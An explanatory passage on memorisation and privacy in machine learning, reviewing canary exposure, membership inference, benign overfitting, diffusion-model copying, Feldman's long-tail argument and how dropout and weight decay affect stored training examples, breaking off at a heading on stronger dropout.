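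Carlini and colleagues infer that unintended memorisation "seems to be a necessary component of training", since exposure rises while the model is learning and not afterwards. "Necessary" goes too far for a curve from one small model, and the differentially private models in the same paper learned the text with very little exposure. The narrower conclusion is safe: overtraining did not cause the memorisation, because the memorisation came first. (Some passages in the Pythia language models also show up as memorised early in pretraining.)

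This memorisation can still involve some overfitting, because a generalisation gap can open before overtraining begins, and Carlini and colleagues deliberately write "overtraining" where others would write "overfitting". By the averaging argument, a stored secret always increases the gap a little. So "memorisation without overfitting" can mean that the validation loss has not begun to rise, or that the gap is too small to notice. A gap of exactly zero would require negative scores elsewhere to cancel the secret's.

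The finding holds for real secrets as well as artificial canaries. The emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, contain social security and credit card numbers that employees had sent each other. Carlini and colleagues trained a separate model on each of several employees' emails, again to the minimum validation loss, and measured the exposure of ten such numbers. They could extract three of the ten, each in under an hour of computing. Several of the others had exposures of only 10 to 16 bits, well below the level needed for extraction.

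Two models with the same accuracy can also differ widely in what they store. Carlini and colleagues trained a larger word-level model on 500 MB of Wikipedia text under many different training settings, with a canary of eight random words inserted five times. Test perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, correlated only weakly with exposure (*r* = −0.32). This was partly because many of the settings produced poor models, but even among good models of similar quality, some stored the canary far more strongly than others. A developer who compared those models on test loss alone would have no reason to prefer one that stored it less strongly.

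A model can memorise a secret while its validation loss is still falling, but it does not memorise every secret in its training data. The one-in-a-billion canaries in Smart Compose, Google's email model, had negligible exposure. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the quantity of data, since the model trains on a given canary far less often than a small model that trains for many epochs. The 600,000-parameter model went over its 5 MB of data repeatedly, so a sentence inserted once still contributed to many updates. Even in that model, there was only doubtful evidence of memorisation after a single epoch.

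### Larger models and next-token accuracy

The best-known claim that large language models memorise without overfitting comes from Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and defined the start of overfitting as the first epoch in which validation perplexity rose. Larger models had generally memorised more of the training text before that point.

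Tirumala and colleagues, however, counted any position in the training text as memorised if the model's most probable next token was the correct one. Their measure is therefore next-token accuracy on training data, as they note. A model that completes "the United States of" with "America" is counted as having memorised a token, whether or not it trained on that sentence. Larger models also predict unseen text better, so their accuracy on training text would be higher even if they stored nothing.

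The averaging argument provides the missing correction. With next-token accuracy as the measure of performance, average counterfactual memorisation is roughly accuracy on training text minus accuracy on validation text. These invented figures show how the two measures can come apart at the point where validation perplexity is lowest:

| | Accuracy on training text | Accuracy on validation text | Average memorisation |
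|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| Large model | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

The large model has memorised a third more than the smaller model by the definition in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, but the same amount by the counterfactual definition. The real difference between the models may well be positive, but training accuracy alone is not enough to establish it.

*Memorization in deep learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), makes the same criticism more bluntly, stating that the measure is accuracy and cannot identify memorisation. Oddly, the survey also cites the paper as evidence that overfitting is not responsible for memorisation.

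The objection is weaker against some of the other results. Tirumala and colleagues counted how many epochs each model needed to predict 90% of the training tokens correctly. Models of this size predict a far smaller share correctly on unseen articles, so reaching 90% does require storage, and larger models reached it in fewer epochs. In another test, they put a unique number in front of every training passage. A 125-million-parameter model then reached a given accuracy sooner, and the gain was larger than from adding the numbers to the vocabulary without using them. Since each number helps only with its own passage, this suggests that the model was linking numbers to particular passages. Neither result shows that the storage happened before validation perplexity rose, though.

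Their experiment on forgetting has the same weakness as the headline result. They took a partly trained model, trained it once on the validation set, then returned to the ordinary training data and tracked accuracy on the validation text. Accuracy dropped quickly and then levelled off at a floor that was higher for larger models, which they interpreted as larger models forgetting less. But the validation set is more Wikipedia text, which a larger model would predict better even without training on it, so the floor reflects both memory of the text and general skill at prediction. A comparison within a single model avoids this problem. When they repeated the validation set several times before moving on, the 125-million-parameter model's floor rose by an amount on the order of 0.01. Only the repetition differed, so that increase does look like lasting storage.

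All these models were trained with dropout and weight decay set to zero, so the results are evidence about unregularised models and do not show whether either regulariser would have reduced memorisation.

### Overfitting that no one could extract

Arnold reviews this literature and concludes that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for memorisation. Models can store secrets when validation loss is at its minimum, which supports the claim that overfitting is not necessary, at least if overfitting means overtraining. The claim that it is sufficient can be tested on a very simple model.

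Suppose each target is a weighted sum of 50 input features plus random noise of variance σ², with inputs and noise drawn from normal distributions. Least squares picks the 50 coefficients that give the lowest squared error on 100 such points. The noise in the 100 targets can vary in 100 independent directions. The 50 coefficients fit the noise exactly in 50 of those directions and not at all in the other 50, so the training error is (1 − 50/100)σ², half the noise variance.

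The absorbed noise is now part of the coefficients, and it spoils their predictions on new points. For normally distributed inputs it adds 50/(100 − 50 − 1) ≈ 1.02 times σ² to the σ² that no model could avoid. Replacing 100 with 99 gives the error on a point that the fit has left out:

| Average squared error | Multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| On the 100 training points | 0.50 |
| On new points | 2.02 |
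| On each training point, after refitting to the other 99 | 2.04 |

A test error four times the training error is severe overfitting, yet the 50 coefficients cannot reproduce the 100 targets. Even with the inputs, their predictions miss the true targets by about 0.7σ, and infinitely many other sets of targets would have produced the same coefficients. However, someone who already had all the inputs and 99 of the targets could solve for the last one from the coefficients.

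Graded measures still detect the influence of individual points. Raising one target by 1 and refitting raises the prediction at that point by 0.5 on average, so each point pulls the fit about halfway towards its own noise. Leaving a point out removes this pull and raises the average squared error on it from 0.50σ² to 2.04σ², which gives an average counterfactual score of 1.54σ². The generalisation gap is 1.52σ², and the difference of 0.02σ² comes from training on 99 points instead of 100. The influence is spread fairly evenly over all the points here, whereas much of it was concentrated in one sentence in the canary experiment.

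Whether overfitting is sufficient for memorisation therefore depends on how memorisation is measured. If memorisation means a positive counterfactual score, overfitting guarantees it for some examples, because an average can be positive only if at least one of its terms is. Overfitting does not guarantee memorisation in the sense that someone could extract a training example from the model.

### Whether membership inference needs overfitting

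Overfitting helps an attacker who only wants to infer whether a data point was in the training set, even when the model cannot reproduce its training examples. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) analyses this connection by giving an attacker a data point either from the training set or from the distribution behind it. It defines the attacker's advantage as the share of training points flagged as training data minus the share of other points flagged the same way.

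The simplest membership inference attack on a classifier flags a point as training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. It flags training points at the rate of the training accuracy and new points at the rate of the test accuracy, so its advantage is the difference between the two. If a model is right on 95% of its training data and 75% of new data, the advantage is 0.2. Yeom and colleagues prove that overfitting is sufficient for an attacker to gain such an advantage, which in some cases is directly proportional to the gap. On image classifiers, a similarly simple attack did almost as well as a published one that needed much more computation and background knowledge.

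The least-squares model is also vulnerable. Its typical error is about 0.7σ on a training point and 1.4σ on a new one. An attacker who flags every point with an error below 0.96σ as a training point would catch about 83% of the training points and wrongly flag about 50% of the others, for an advantage of roughly 0.3. The attacker learns something about which points were in the training set without recovering any target.

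Yeom and colleagues also prove that overfitting is not necessary for membership to leak. They replace an ordinary training algorithm with a malicious one, whose models generalise nearly as well but reveal through their outputs exactly which points they trained on. They built such a version for image classifiers, and it let an attacker recover membership however well the model generalised, while reducing accuracy very little. The construction rules out any theorem that good generalisation by itself protects membership. It is poor evidence about ordinary training, for which the canaries and the digit images are better evidence because those models came from standard training methods.

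In the other direction, the simple attacker's guaranteed advantage is only as large as the gap, so a gap of one percentage point guarantees an advantage of 0.01. A better attack could still succeed on particular individuals.

### Benign overfitting

In the least-squares example, the absorbed noise made predictions worse everywhere. But a model can sometimes fit even the noise in its training data and still do well on new data, which is called "benign overfitting". According to the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, ordinary overfitting distorts the whole function, while benign overfitting distorts it only close to the memorised points. A new input that is not too near any of those points gets a prediction based on the general pattern.

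A predictor can store every training example and still achieve the lowest possible test error. Suppose it has learned the true function perfectly and also keeps a list of its training inputs with their noisy targets. It returns the stored target for any input on the list and uses the function for all others. Its training error is zero, and its test error is σ², the minimum, because new inputs are almost never on the list.

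Feldman makes essentially this point about data in which an exact input almost never recurs: one can alter any learning algorithm to fit its whole training set, or none of it, with almost no effect on its error on new data. Validation loss alone therefore cannot rule out any amount of memorisation. The gap between training and validation loss does reveal it in this example, where the gap equals σ², but only because the predictor has stored every training example. If it had stored only ten examples out of a million, the gap would be σ²/100,000.

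In real networks, memorised examples affect predictions for similar inputs, because the network does not store them in a separate list. Feldman argues that this can improve predictions when new data contain more of the same rare kinds of example.

### Timing in diffusion models

Early stopping can't prevent memorisation that comes as early as it did for the canary, but it can work for image generators, where memorisation comes later in training. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. It learns to do this by predicting the noise added to its training images. A network that fully minimised its training loss would only generate copies of those images.

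Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a network of 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted each one as a copy if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs in the training set. The number of steps before copying began grew in proportion to the size of the training set, at roughly 300 steps per photograph, so a model trained on 1,000 photographs begins to copy after about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 after about 3 million. Stopping after image quality peaks but before copying begins gives good images and no detected copies. With a few hundred photographs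 or fewer, copying has already begun by the time the images are good.

Larger collections delayed copying in proportion to their size even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole collection at every step, so that after a given number of steps all the models had processed each example equally often. In their other runs, each step used up to 512 photographs, so at 300 steps per photograph each had gone through the network about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the collection. Repetition could therefore have explained the delay in those runs.

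Their explanation is that the network learns smooth functions first. The ideal noise-removing function for the whole population of faces is smooth, while the function that reproduces a particular training set has sharp features around each photograph. They solved a simplified model exactly, using normally distributed data and a network whose first layer stays fixed at random values. In this model, training proceeds along many independent directions, each at its own speed. The network learns the general pattern along the fast directions, whose speed does not depend on the number of examples. It learns the details of the particular sample along the slow directions, and when it has many more parameters than examples, the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of examples.

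Overfitting came before reproduction here, the opposite of the order in the canary experiment. Training and test loss were nearly identical at first, then test loss began to rise, and copies appeared only after a further delay. The difference in measures probably explains part of the contrast. Exposure detects a slight preference for one number over others, whereas a generated copy requires the model to reproduce nearly a whole photograph. In the digit experiment, where van den Burg and Williams used a graded score, the highest values grew before a gap opened between training and test loss, as in the canary experiment. The material also differs, since a face shares most of its structure with other faces, while a random number has nothing in common with the text around it.

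The evidence for early stopping comes from networks of 1 to 16 million parameters and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Wider networks reached both stages sooner, in proportion to their width. Most of the runs used gradient descent with momentum, although practitioners usually train diffusion models with Adam. On artificial data, Bonnaire and colleagues found the same two stages with Adam, but after far fewer steps, so a safe stopping time for one optimiser may be too late for another. Finding no copies among 10,000 generated images also does not rule out that the model would reproduce a training photograph once in a million images.

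## Why dropout and weight decay can leave stored examples in place

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman argues that fitting the peculiarities of a training set often isn't a mistake, although dropout and weight decay both assume it is. If much of the data consists of rare cases, a model has to memorise single examples to predict well, and it can't avoid storing useless ones along with the useful ones. Dropout and weight decay are similarly indiscriminate, because they weaken stored examples without any information about which of them are secrets.

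### The long-tail argument

Feldman notes that classifiers trained on modern image and text datasets typically get 95% to 100% of their training examples right, but often only 50% to 80% of new ones. Large datasets inevitably contain outliers and wrong labels, so a model with near-perfect training accuracy must have fitted those too. The puzzle is that the most accurate models do this even though regularisation should prevent it.

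The explanation has four premises:

1. Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, show different species, close up, in foliage or against the sky.
2. The frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail. A few are common, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data.
3. A model predicts a subpopulation poorly until it has trained on at least one member of it.
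4. A single example does not reveal how common its subpopulation is.

Suppose a training set of *n* examples contains one photograph of a kingfisher in fog. If about one in *n* photographs in the underlying population shows the same thing, storing the label improves predictions for a group that will probably turn up again. If such photographs are a thousand times rarer, storing the label gains almost nothing. The training set looks the same either way, so a model that doesn't fit single examples also loses the useful ones.

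Feldman proves a version of this for a simple setting in which each subpopulation has one fixed label. Call an example a singleton if it is the only one from its subpopulation in the training set. Then

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons the model gets wrong}$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

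where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation turns up exactly once in *n* draws is proportional to α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that did.

In a numerical example, Feldman takes 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, all of it from subpopulations missing from the training set. A model that guesses the singletons' labels instead of learning them has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

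This increase in generalisation error comes from subpopulations with frequencies of around 1/*n*. If every subpopulation were either common or far rarer than that, the training set could still contain many singletons, but ignoring them would barely increase the error.

The argument also covers some wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label, the best policy is to store it, and a model that follows this policy will also store the singleton labels that are wrong. But if a wrong label is in a subpopulation with many other examples, those examples show the correct label, and storing the wrong one can do harm.

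Storing training examples helps only if it affects predictions for new inputs. The predictor described earlier combines the true function with a separate list of training examples, and that list doesn't improve its predictions for new inputs. Feldman excludes such cases by assuming that a model's prediction for a training example tends to carry over to the rest of that example's subpopulation. This holds for nearest-neighbour methods when subpopulations form tight clusters. Feldman proves it for some linear classifiers with very many features and considers it likely for deep networks.

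The theorem quantifies the error that regularisation adds. A regularised model fits a label only if the fall in training error outweighs the penalty for the extra complexity, which Feldman represents as a cap on every example's memorisation score. With ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations, a cap of 0.5 adds 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 training examples, and 3.5 points for a group with the same structure but only 10,000 examples. A single regulariser applied to both groups would therefore add more than twice as much error for the smaller one.

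### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real images. They scored each training image by counterfactual memorisation, measuring performance as the probability that a model gives the image its recorded label. To estimate the scores, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. Each network trained on a random 70% of the training images.

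About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the same number of random images. The difference is modest, but the memorised images included outliers and mislabelled pictures that probably added little or nothing to accuracy, so the useful ones must have contributed more than the average suggests.

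A second test looked for pairs made up of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class. To qualify, the training image had to raise the probability of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100 contained 1,015 such pairs. They involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set, and retrained:

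| Accuracy on | All training images | Without the images in the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The full test set | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 influenced test images | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Nearly all of the drop on the full test set comes from the 888 images. So these training images helped with a few similar test images and had almost no effect on the rest, as the long-tail argument predicts.

The size of the effect is less certain. Feldman and Zhang selected the training images for their influence on these particular test images, so removing them would probably reduce accuracy less on a fresh test set. Influences above 0.4 also came almost entirely from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which CIFAR-100 contains because of how its creators collected it. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and in most of those pairs the training and test images were similar pictures from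 different sources. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 influential pairs on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on language tasks, using an approximate measure of memorisation that avoids training thousands of models. Removing the most memorised examples again reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

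Much of what a network memorises may still be useless. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them noticeably affected a test image. The test set is only a fifth the size of the training set, so many useful images would have had no matching test image, and the true share is unknown. *SoK* also distinguishes the rare samples that a model memorises from the smaller number that noticeably affect a test sample.

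### Tasks that require irrelevant detail

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, but a phone number in an email is part of the email's content. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to whole examples.

In one task, every example is a string of bits, and the model has to name the subpopulation that a new string came from. Each subpopulation fixes the bits at a few randomly chosen positions, and the rest are random. With many strings from one subpopulation, a model could compare them, find the fixed positions and discard everything else. With only one string, it can't tell the fixed bits from the random ones, so it has to keep most of the string, including bits irrelevant to the answer.

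Brown and colleagues prove that any algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy on this task must retain a constant fraction of the information in its training set. Much of this information would be useless to someone who already knew the true distribution. In a second task, predicting the next bit in noisy copies of unknown reference strings, the model must retain almost everything about a large subset of its examples. Both results hold for every learning algorithm and type of model. A regulariser that removed the irrelevant detail would therefore reduce accuracy on these tasks.

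The theorems depend on strong assumptions. The subpopulations must be independent of each other, which is a considerable simplification of real language and images, and the training set must be small enough to leave many singletons. With *N* equally common subpopulations, a training set several times larger than *N* (on the order of *N* log *N*) will usually contain no singletons, and a far smaller model is then sufficient. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), which builds on this work, also finds memorisation necessary in high-dimensional problems with only one relevant sample.

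Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of their result to hold without independence, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't tell which is which. Emails seem to fit this description, because some details of a message help predict the sender's other messages, others don't, and a learner can't tell which from a single message.

### Objections to the long-tail argument

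*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether the necessity results apply to more typical datasets. It also warns that memorising errors may make a model worse if the noise rate is high. Feldman's theorem partly allows for this, because not storing a singleton's label adds less error when that label is only slightly more probable than the next most likely one.

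Memorisation can also prevent a network from learning a better rule. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues studied networks that learn a simple explanation for most of the data and memorise the exceptions. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network could reach zero training loss by learning to recognise grass and memorising the few cows on beaches. With no loss left to reduce, training would not push the network to learn what a cow looks like. The memorised exceptions hide the rule's failure during training, but the network will do badly on new cows that aren't on grass.

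Memorisation may also help a model generalise. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* argues that storing an exception can protect a general rule, because fitting penguins with the same structure as other birds might distort a network's predictions for all birds. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare features can help a model handle new combinations of features. So whether memorisation helps depends on the data and on what else the model has learned.

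"Necessary" in these theorems means necessary for close to the best possible accuracy, and a developer may prefer to give up some accuracy for privacy. The theorems do not imply that a model needs any particular secret. If developers knew which strings were secrets, they could delete them before training with almost no loss of accuracy. But neither the training procedure nor the regulariser is given this information.

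### A toy model of the two regularisers

A small least-squares problem illustrates how dropout and weight decay each affect a stored example, though real networks differ from it in ways discussed below.

Each fact in a training set of *n* examples has a target value *t* and its own feature, which equals 1 in the *k* examples that contain the fact and 0 in the rest. The model's prediction is the feature multiplied by a weight *w*. Without regularisation, the best weight is *w* = *t*, so the model stores the fact completely whether it occurs once or 10,000 times.

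Weight decay adds a penalty to the average loss. The terms that involve *w* are

$$\frac{k}{2n}(t-w)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2, \qquad\text{with a minimum at}\qquad w = \frac{k}{k+n\lambda}\,t$$

The penalty has the same effect as adding *n*λ examples in which the target is zero. If *n*λ is 9, a fact that occurs once is averaged with nine zeros, so the model keeps 10% of the fact's target value. With 100,000 training examples, this happens when λ is 0.00009.

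With dropout at rate *p* on the feature, averaging the loss over the random masks gives

$$\frac{k}{2n}\left[(t-w)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,w^2\right], \qquad\text{with a minimum at}\qquad w = (1-p)\,t$$

Dropout penalises a feature's weight only in examples that contain the feature. A fact that occurs ten times as often therefore receives ten times the penalty, but also ten times the pull towards its target, so its frequency doesn't change the balance between the two.

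| Occurrences of the fact | Share of the target kept with weight decay, *n*λ = 9 | Share kept with dropout, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

Weight decay weakens the storage of rare facts. Measured by squared error, the counterfactual memorisation of a fact that occurs once falls from *t*² to 0.19*t*². But the share of *t* that the model retains depends only on *k* and *n*λ, so it retains 10% for both a rare bird's label and a stranger's phone number if each is seen once. A penalty strong enough to erase the phone number would also erase the label, causing the loss of accuracy that Feldman describes.

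Dropout shrinks predictions for rare and common facts by the same proportion. At a rate of 0.5, the predictions for a secret seen once and a fact seen 10,000 times are both half their target values, so anyone who knew the dropout rate could recover the originals by doubling the predictions.

Even a large reduction in a model's preference for a canary may not lower the canary's exposure, because exposure depends on rank. Suppose a model would score all billion nine-digit numbers equally, but training on one of them, the canary, has raised its score. Cutting that increase by 90% would still leave the canary ranked first, with the maximum exposure of 29.9 bits.

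In practice the other scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution, the highest of a billion is about 6 standard deviations above the average. If a canary would have scored exactly average without training, and training raises its score by 100 standard deviations, the weight decay in the table shrinks that boost to 10 and the canary still ranks first. A boost of 20 shrinks to 2, so about 2.3% of the other numbers score higher and exposure drops to about 5.5 bits. Weight decay can therefore lower exposure, but only if training did not put the canary too far ahead of the other numbers. Dropout at 0.5 would reduce the boost of 20 to 10 and leave the canary in first place.

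Classification works in a similar way. A slight preference for the stored label is enough if nothing favours another label. But if a photograph of an ordinary dog is labelled "cat", all the correctly labelled dog photographs push the model towards "dog", which may outweigh a weakened preference for "cat". A random phone number has no such competing examples. This may help to explain why regularisers can suppress wrong labels in some settings and still leave secrets in place.

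### Dropout is lenient to rare, informative features

For some models, dropout favours rare features more strongly than the toy model suggests. In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) analysed dropout on the input features of simple statistical models. For linear regression, they found that dropout amounts to an L2 penalty applied after rescaling every feature to the same overall size, which agrees with the toy model.

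In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two classes, the penalty also depends on the model's confidence. If *q*ᵢ is the predicted probability for example *i*, dropout at rate *p* adds approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2$$

to the total loss. A weight costs nothing in examples where its feature *x*ᵢⱼ is zero. In the remaining examples it costs little if the prediction is confident, because *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *q* is 0.99. A rare feature can therefore keep a large weight if the model makes confident predictions whenever the feature is present. Ordinary weight decay charges the same for a weight of a given size however rarely its feature occurs.

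Wager and colleagues demonstrated the difference with artificial data. All the useful information was in 50 rare features, each active 4% of the time, and another 1,000 features were always active but useless. The models trained on only 75 examples, so each useful feature occurred about three times. With both regularisers at their best settings, dropout reached 73% accuracy and the L2 penalty 66% on test examples with at least some of the useful features active. Over all test examples, the figures were 55% and 53%, because most examples contained little or no useful information.

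This leniency helps learning, and Wager and colleagues suggest that it explains why dropout works well for classifying documents, where a rare word can be very informative. It is a drawback for privacy because a secret can also be rare and highly informative about what follows. For example, a person's name might occur in only one email and perfectly predict the next few digits. The penalty also does not depend on the training labels, so dropout penalises a confident prediction equally whether it is true, false or private.

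Dropout favours a rare, informative feature only when it combines with other features to produce confident predictions. The formula is also an approximation, and it tends to understate the true penalty when predictions are very confident, as they are for a well-memorised secret. Still, *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) analysed the exact penalty and also concluded that it falls less heavily on rare features than on frequent ones. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) reached the related result that dropout acts as a regulariser based on Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters.

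### Tuning on validation loss

A strong enough regulariser would erase almost anything, but developers usually choose its strength by training models with several values of λ or *p* and keeping the value that gives the lowest validation loss. This procedure does not favour values that remove a secret that has no effect on other predictions.

Suppose one email in the training data contains a phone number that never occurs in the validation set. Erasing the number from the model would not change the validation loss. By contrast, rare but useful facts sometimes recur in the validation set, so regularisation strong enough to erase them raises the loss. Tuning therefore favours regularisation weak enough to keep these facts, which can leave the phone number stored too.

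If the targets in the toy model contain random noise and the true values of the facts vary around zero, the *n*λ that minimises error on new data is the noise variance divided by the mean square of the true values, however often each fact occurs. This is Krogh and Hertz's result for linear networks, applied to separate features. If the noise variance is a tenth of the mean square, the best *n*λ is 0.1, and a fact that occurs once keeps 91% of its target value. The table's setting of 9 would be best only if the noise variance were nine times the mean square.

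So on clean data, the best-tuned weight decay leaves single stored examples almost intact. Feldman and Zhang suggest that networks memorise seemingly useless labels because practitioners across deep learning have unintentionally tuned their methods this way, for the highest accuracy on long-tailed and mostly noiseless data.

An experiment by Brown and colleagues shows how much a model chosen in this way can store. They generated 500 strings of 1,000 bits from 500 equally common subpopulations, each with about 17% of its bit positions fixed. They searched for the training settings that gave the lowest error on new strings, and only then attacked the models. The attacker had only the label of a singleton and the ability to query the model. One attack started from a random string and went through it bit by bit, keeping whichever value made the model more confident in that label.

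This attack recovered the singletons from logistic regression without error, including the roughly 830 bits per string that were irrelevant to the task. It got 6.0% of the bits wrong on a network with one hidden layer, and a second attack, which took a majority vote over many random strings, got 2.3% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. In one training run, the network stored the singletons well before it could use them to classify new strings. After about 750 steps, the attacker could recover almost 90% of the bits, but the network still misclassified nearly all new strings from the same subpopulations.

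The search varied the optimiser, learning rate, number of training steps and network width, but not dropout or weight decay. It shows that choosing settings for accuracy can leave nearly complete copies of training examples in a model, but not how dropout or weight decay would have affected them. *The Secret Sharer* reports a consistent result for word-level language models, in which test perplexity correlated only weakly with exposure across many settings.

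Validation loss rises when memorisation spoils other predictions. If memorising the wrong label "cat" for one photo of a dog makes a network misclassify similar dogs, the validation set will probably contain some of them, and tuning will favour a stronger regulariser. But memorising a phone number that appears only after one person's name has almost no effect on predictions for other text, so it barely changes validation loss.

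### Where the toy model fails

The toy model gives every fact one feature, but an example in a real network can activate many units that few other examples activate. Suppose a fact has *m* features of its own, which always occur together. Solving the same equations again gives

$$\text{share kept with weight decay} = \frac{km}{km+n\lambda}, \qquad \text{share kept with dropout} = \frac{m}{m+p/(1-p)}$$

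A fact that has ten features and occurs once keeps 53% under the weight decay in the table, as much as a fact that has one feature and occurs ten times. Under dropout at 0.5, it keeps 91%. Dropout trains a network not to rely on any single unit, but the network can still store an example by spreading it over many units. The single-feature version may therefore greatly overstate how much either regulariser weakens an unusual example.

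The linear toy model also takes its features as given, while a deep network learns its own, and most of the memorisation seems to happen in the layers that learn them. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained the last layer 4,000 times, each time on a random 70% of the data. Only 38 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers had already learned to represent the memorised images much like other members of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorise. The toy model resembles that last layer, so it can't describe how the earlier layers store an example or how a regulariser affects those layers.

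It is also harder to relate the size of the weights to the strength of a memory when a network has several layers. Many networks rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size, which cancels the effect of shrinking all of that layer's weights by the same factor. In a real network, stored examples also share weights with general patterns, so gradients from other data may keep those weights large despite weight decay, or change them and damage the stored example.

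Finally, the formulas describe the end of a long training run in which every example is repeated many times. AdamW changes the balance between the data and the decay because its rescaled steps are relatively larger for weights that rarely receive a gradient, which probably favours rare facts. Large language models are also trained on most of their text about once. A passage then contributes a gradient at a single step, and whether it remains stored depends on how later steps change the weights.

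## Tests on wrong labels

The oldest way to test whether a regulariser prevents memorisation is to train a network on false labels and count how many it reproduces. The results vary widely, depending largely on whether the rest of the training data contradicts the false labels. A network with the usual dropout and weight decay fitted 91% of the random labels on more than a million photographs. In a small arithmetic task, strong weight decay made a network give the right sum even for training examples that had carried a wrong answer.

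### Labels that can only be memorised

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks. If an experimenter replaces every label with a random one, nothing in a photograph predicts its label, so a network that has not trained on the photograph matches the label 10% of the time. Any training accuracy above 10% is memorisation. For a network that fits all the labels, the average counterfactual memorisation score and the generalisation gap in accuracy are both 0.9.

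A random choice among ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so the full set of labels takes about 166,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in language models, a network of 1.65 million parameters could hold about 5.9 million bits. Image networks may have a different capacity, but they are unlikely to have too little for these labels. The experiment therefore tests whether training with a regulariser still produces weights that store the labels.

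In a common variant, the experimenter corrupts only some of the labels, perhaps one in ten. The correctly labelled photographs then provide a general pattern that favours the true class over the wrong label. There is no such pattern when all the labels are random.

### Random labels under ordinary regularisers

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took networks that worked well on real labels and trained them on random labels with the same settings. On CIFAR-10 they tested five networks with between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters: two versions of a small Inception network, a small AlexNet and two plain fully connected networks. Without regularisers, all five fitted between 99.3% and 100% of the random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels.

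With weight decay on, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge.

They trained only one network with dropout, the larger Inception V3, on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing would match 0.1% of the random labels.

| Regularisers | Random labels fitted |
|---|---|
| None | 95.20% |
| Weight decay | 87.81% |
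| Weight decay and dropout | 91.18% |

Weight decay lowered training accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and adding dropout then raised it by about 3. Zhang and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no measure of spread, so the increase may be due to chance. They did not test dropout alone on random labels or vary the strength of either regulariser.

The regularisers clearly helped when the labels were true. Inception V3 classified 77.84% of test images correctly with dropout, weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and 59.80% with none of them. But a network that gains accuracy from a regulariser can still be able to memorise nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical study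 of the debate that followed, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) suggest that these regularisers are "not actually regularizing enough". That is a fair reading of the experiment, but it used regularisers at customary strengths, and stronger settings might have a different effect.

### Turning dropout up

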